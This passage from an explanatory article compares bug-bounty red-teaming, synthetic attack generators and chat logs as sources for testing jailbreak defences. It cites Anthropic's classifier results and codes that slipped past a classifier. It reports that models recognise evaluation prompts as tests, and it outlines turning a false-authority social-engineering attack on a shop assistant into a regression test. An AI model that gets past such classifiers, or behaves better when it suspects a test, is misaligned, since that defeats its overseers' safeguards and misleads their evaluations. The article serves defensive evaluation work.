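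| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new design clearly uses much less compute. Its gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Refusals also fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, since their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%.

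The choice of testers matters too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the system with two classifiers in sequence to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The habits of attack generators

The best argument for synthetic attacks is that developers can make them before anyone has tried a real attack of the same kind. A constitution can cover a new kind of weapon as soon as someone thinks of it, and each synthetic example comes with a label. Developers can also generate as many examples of rare attacks as they need.

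But attack generators tend to produce similar prompts. In the tests in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, AutoDAN found a successful attack for 89.3% of the requests on Vicuna-7B but hardly ever found a second that was clearly different, so generating many more prompts with it would add little variety. The average similarity between its successful attacks was 0.97, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.53 for both PAIR and WildTeaming.

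Defences trained on synthetic attacks can share these gaps, as with WildJailbreak. Anthropic trained its first classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, but testers still found codes that got through.

### Severe harms, intent and timing

Paid testing has its clearest advantage with rare, severe harms. The final version of Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even if every refusal had been a genuine attack, Anthropic would have had to search about 400 million conversations to find 198,000 attempts, the number its testers made. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

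Supporters of logs reply that testers look only where they are told to look. Anthropic's testers worked on a handful of questions about weapons, so they could not have discovered the dating apps or the election platform in the company's misuse report. A log search can find harms that nobody had listed, if the filter keeps them.

Red-team testers are known to be trying to break the system. Users' intent in chat logs is often unknown, so Creo and colleagues ignored it. Synthetic prompts have an intended label, but it can be wrong, so WildTeaming screens its drafts.

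Logs can be the fastest source once an attack is in use, because a single example is enough to start training a defence, as Peng and colleagues showed in *Rapid Response*. Until then, logs contain no examples of the attack. Bounty testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got every question answered on Anthropic's older design, and 100 hours on the only one that did so on the exchange classifier. Red-teaming is slow for one tester, but it can find attacks before the public has access.

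Replayed chat logs largely avoid another weakness of purpose-written tests, which is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, and it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. None of these evaluations was a jailbreak set, but a list of blunt questions about weapons is probably just as easy to recognise.

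### Turning a logged attack into a release test

Anthropic has combined the three sources. It trained its classifiers on synthetic attacks, paid people to try to break them, and used conversations from WildChat to set how readily they refuse. A developer can also turn an attack found in the logs into a permanent test for later models.

Suppose the bookshop has confirmed that the false-editor story gets its assistant to reveal several kinds of secret. The bookshop could then prepare a test for the next version as follows.

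1. Staff remove the customer's details and describe the tactic in general terms, as a false claim of professional authority.
2. A model writes variants with other roles and requests, such as a translator who asks about wholesale prices. It also writes harmless messages that look similar, such as an editor's question about delivery times.
3. Staff keep whole groups of variants out of the training data. Sharma and colleagues did this with 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from training, and Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on attacks from people whose work they had never trained on.
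4. The shop runs the variants through the complete system, including its filters and the software that stops a reply.
5. It replays ordinary conversations to check that the new version doesn't refuse real editors.

If none of 300 independent variants works, the success rate for variants of this kind is probably below 1%, because 3/300 is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to versions an attacker adapts to the new defences, so the shop should also ask a few testers to adapt the story. It should keep the test after the assistant passes, since a later update may let the old attack work again.
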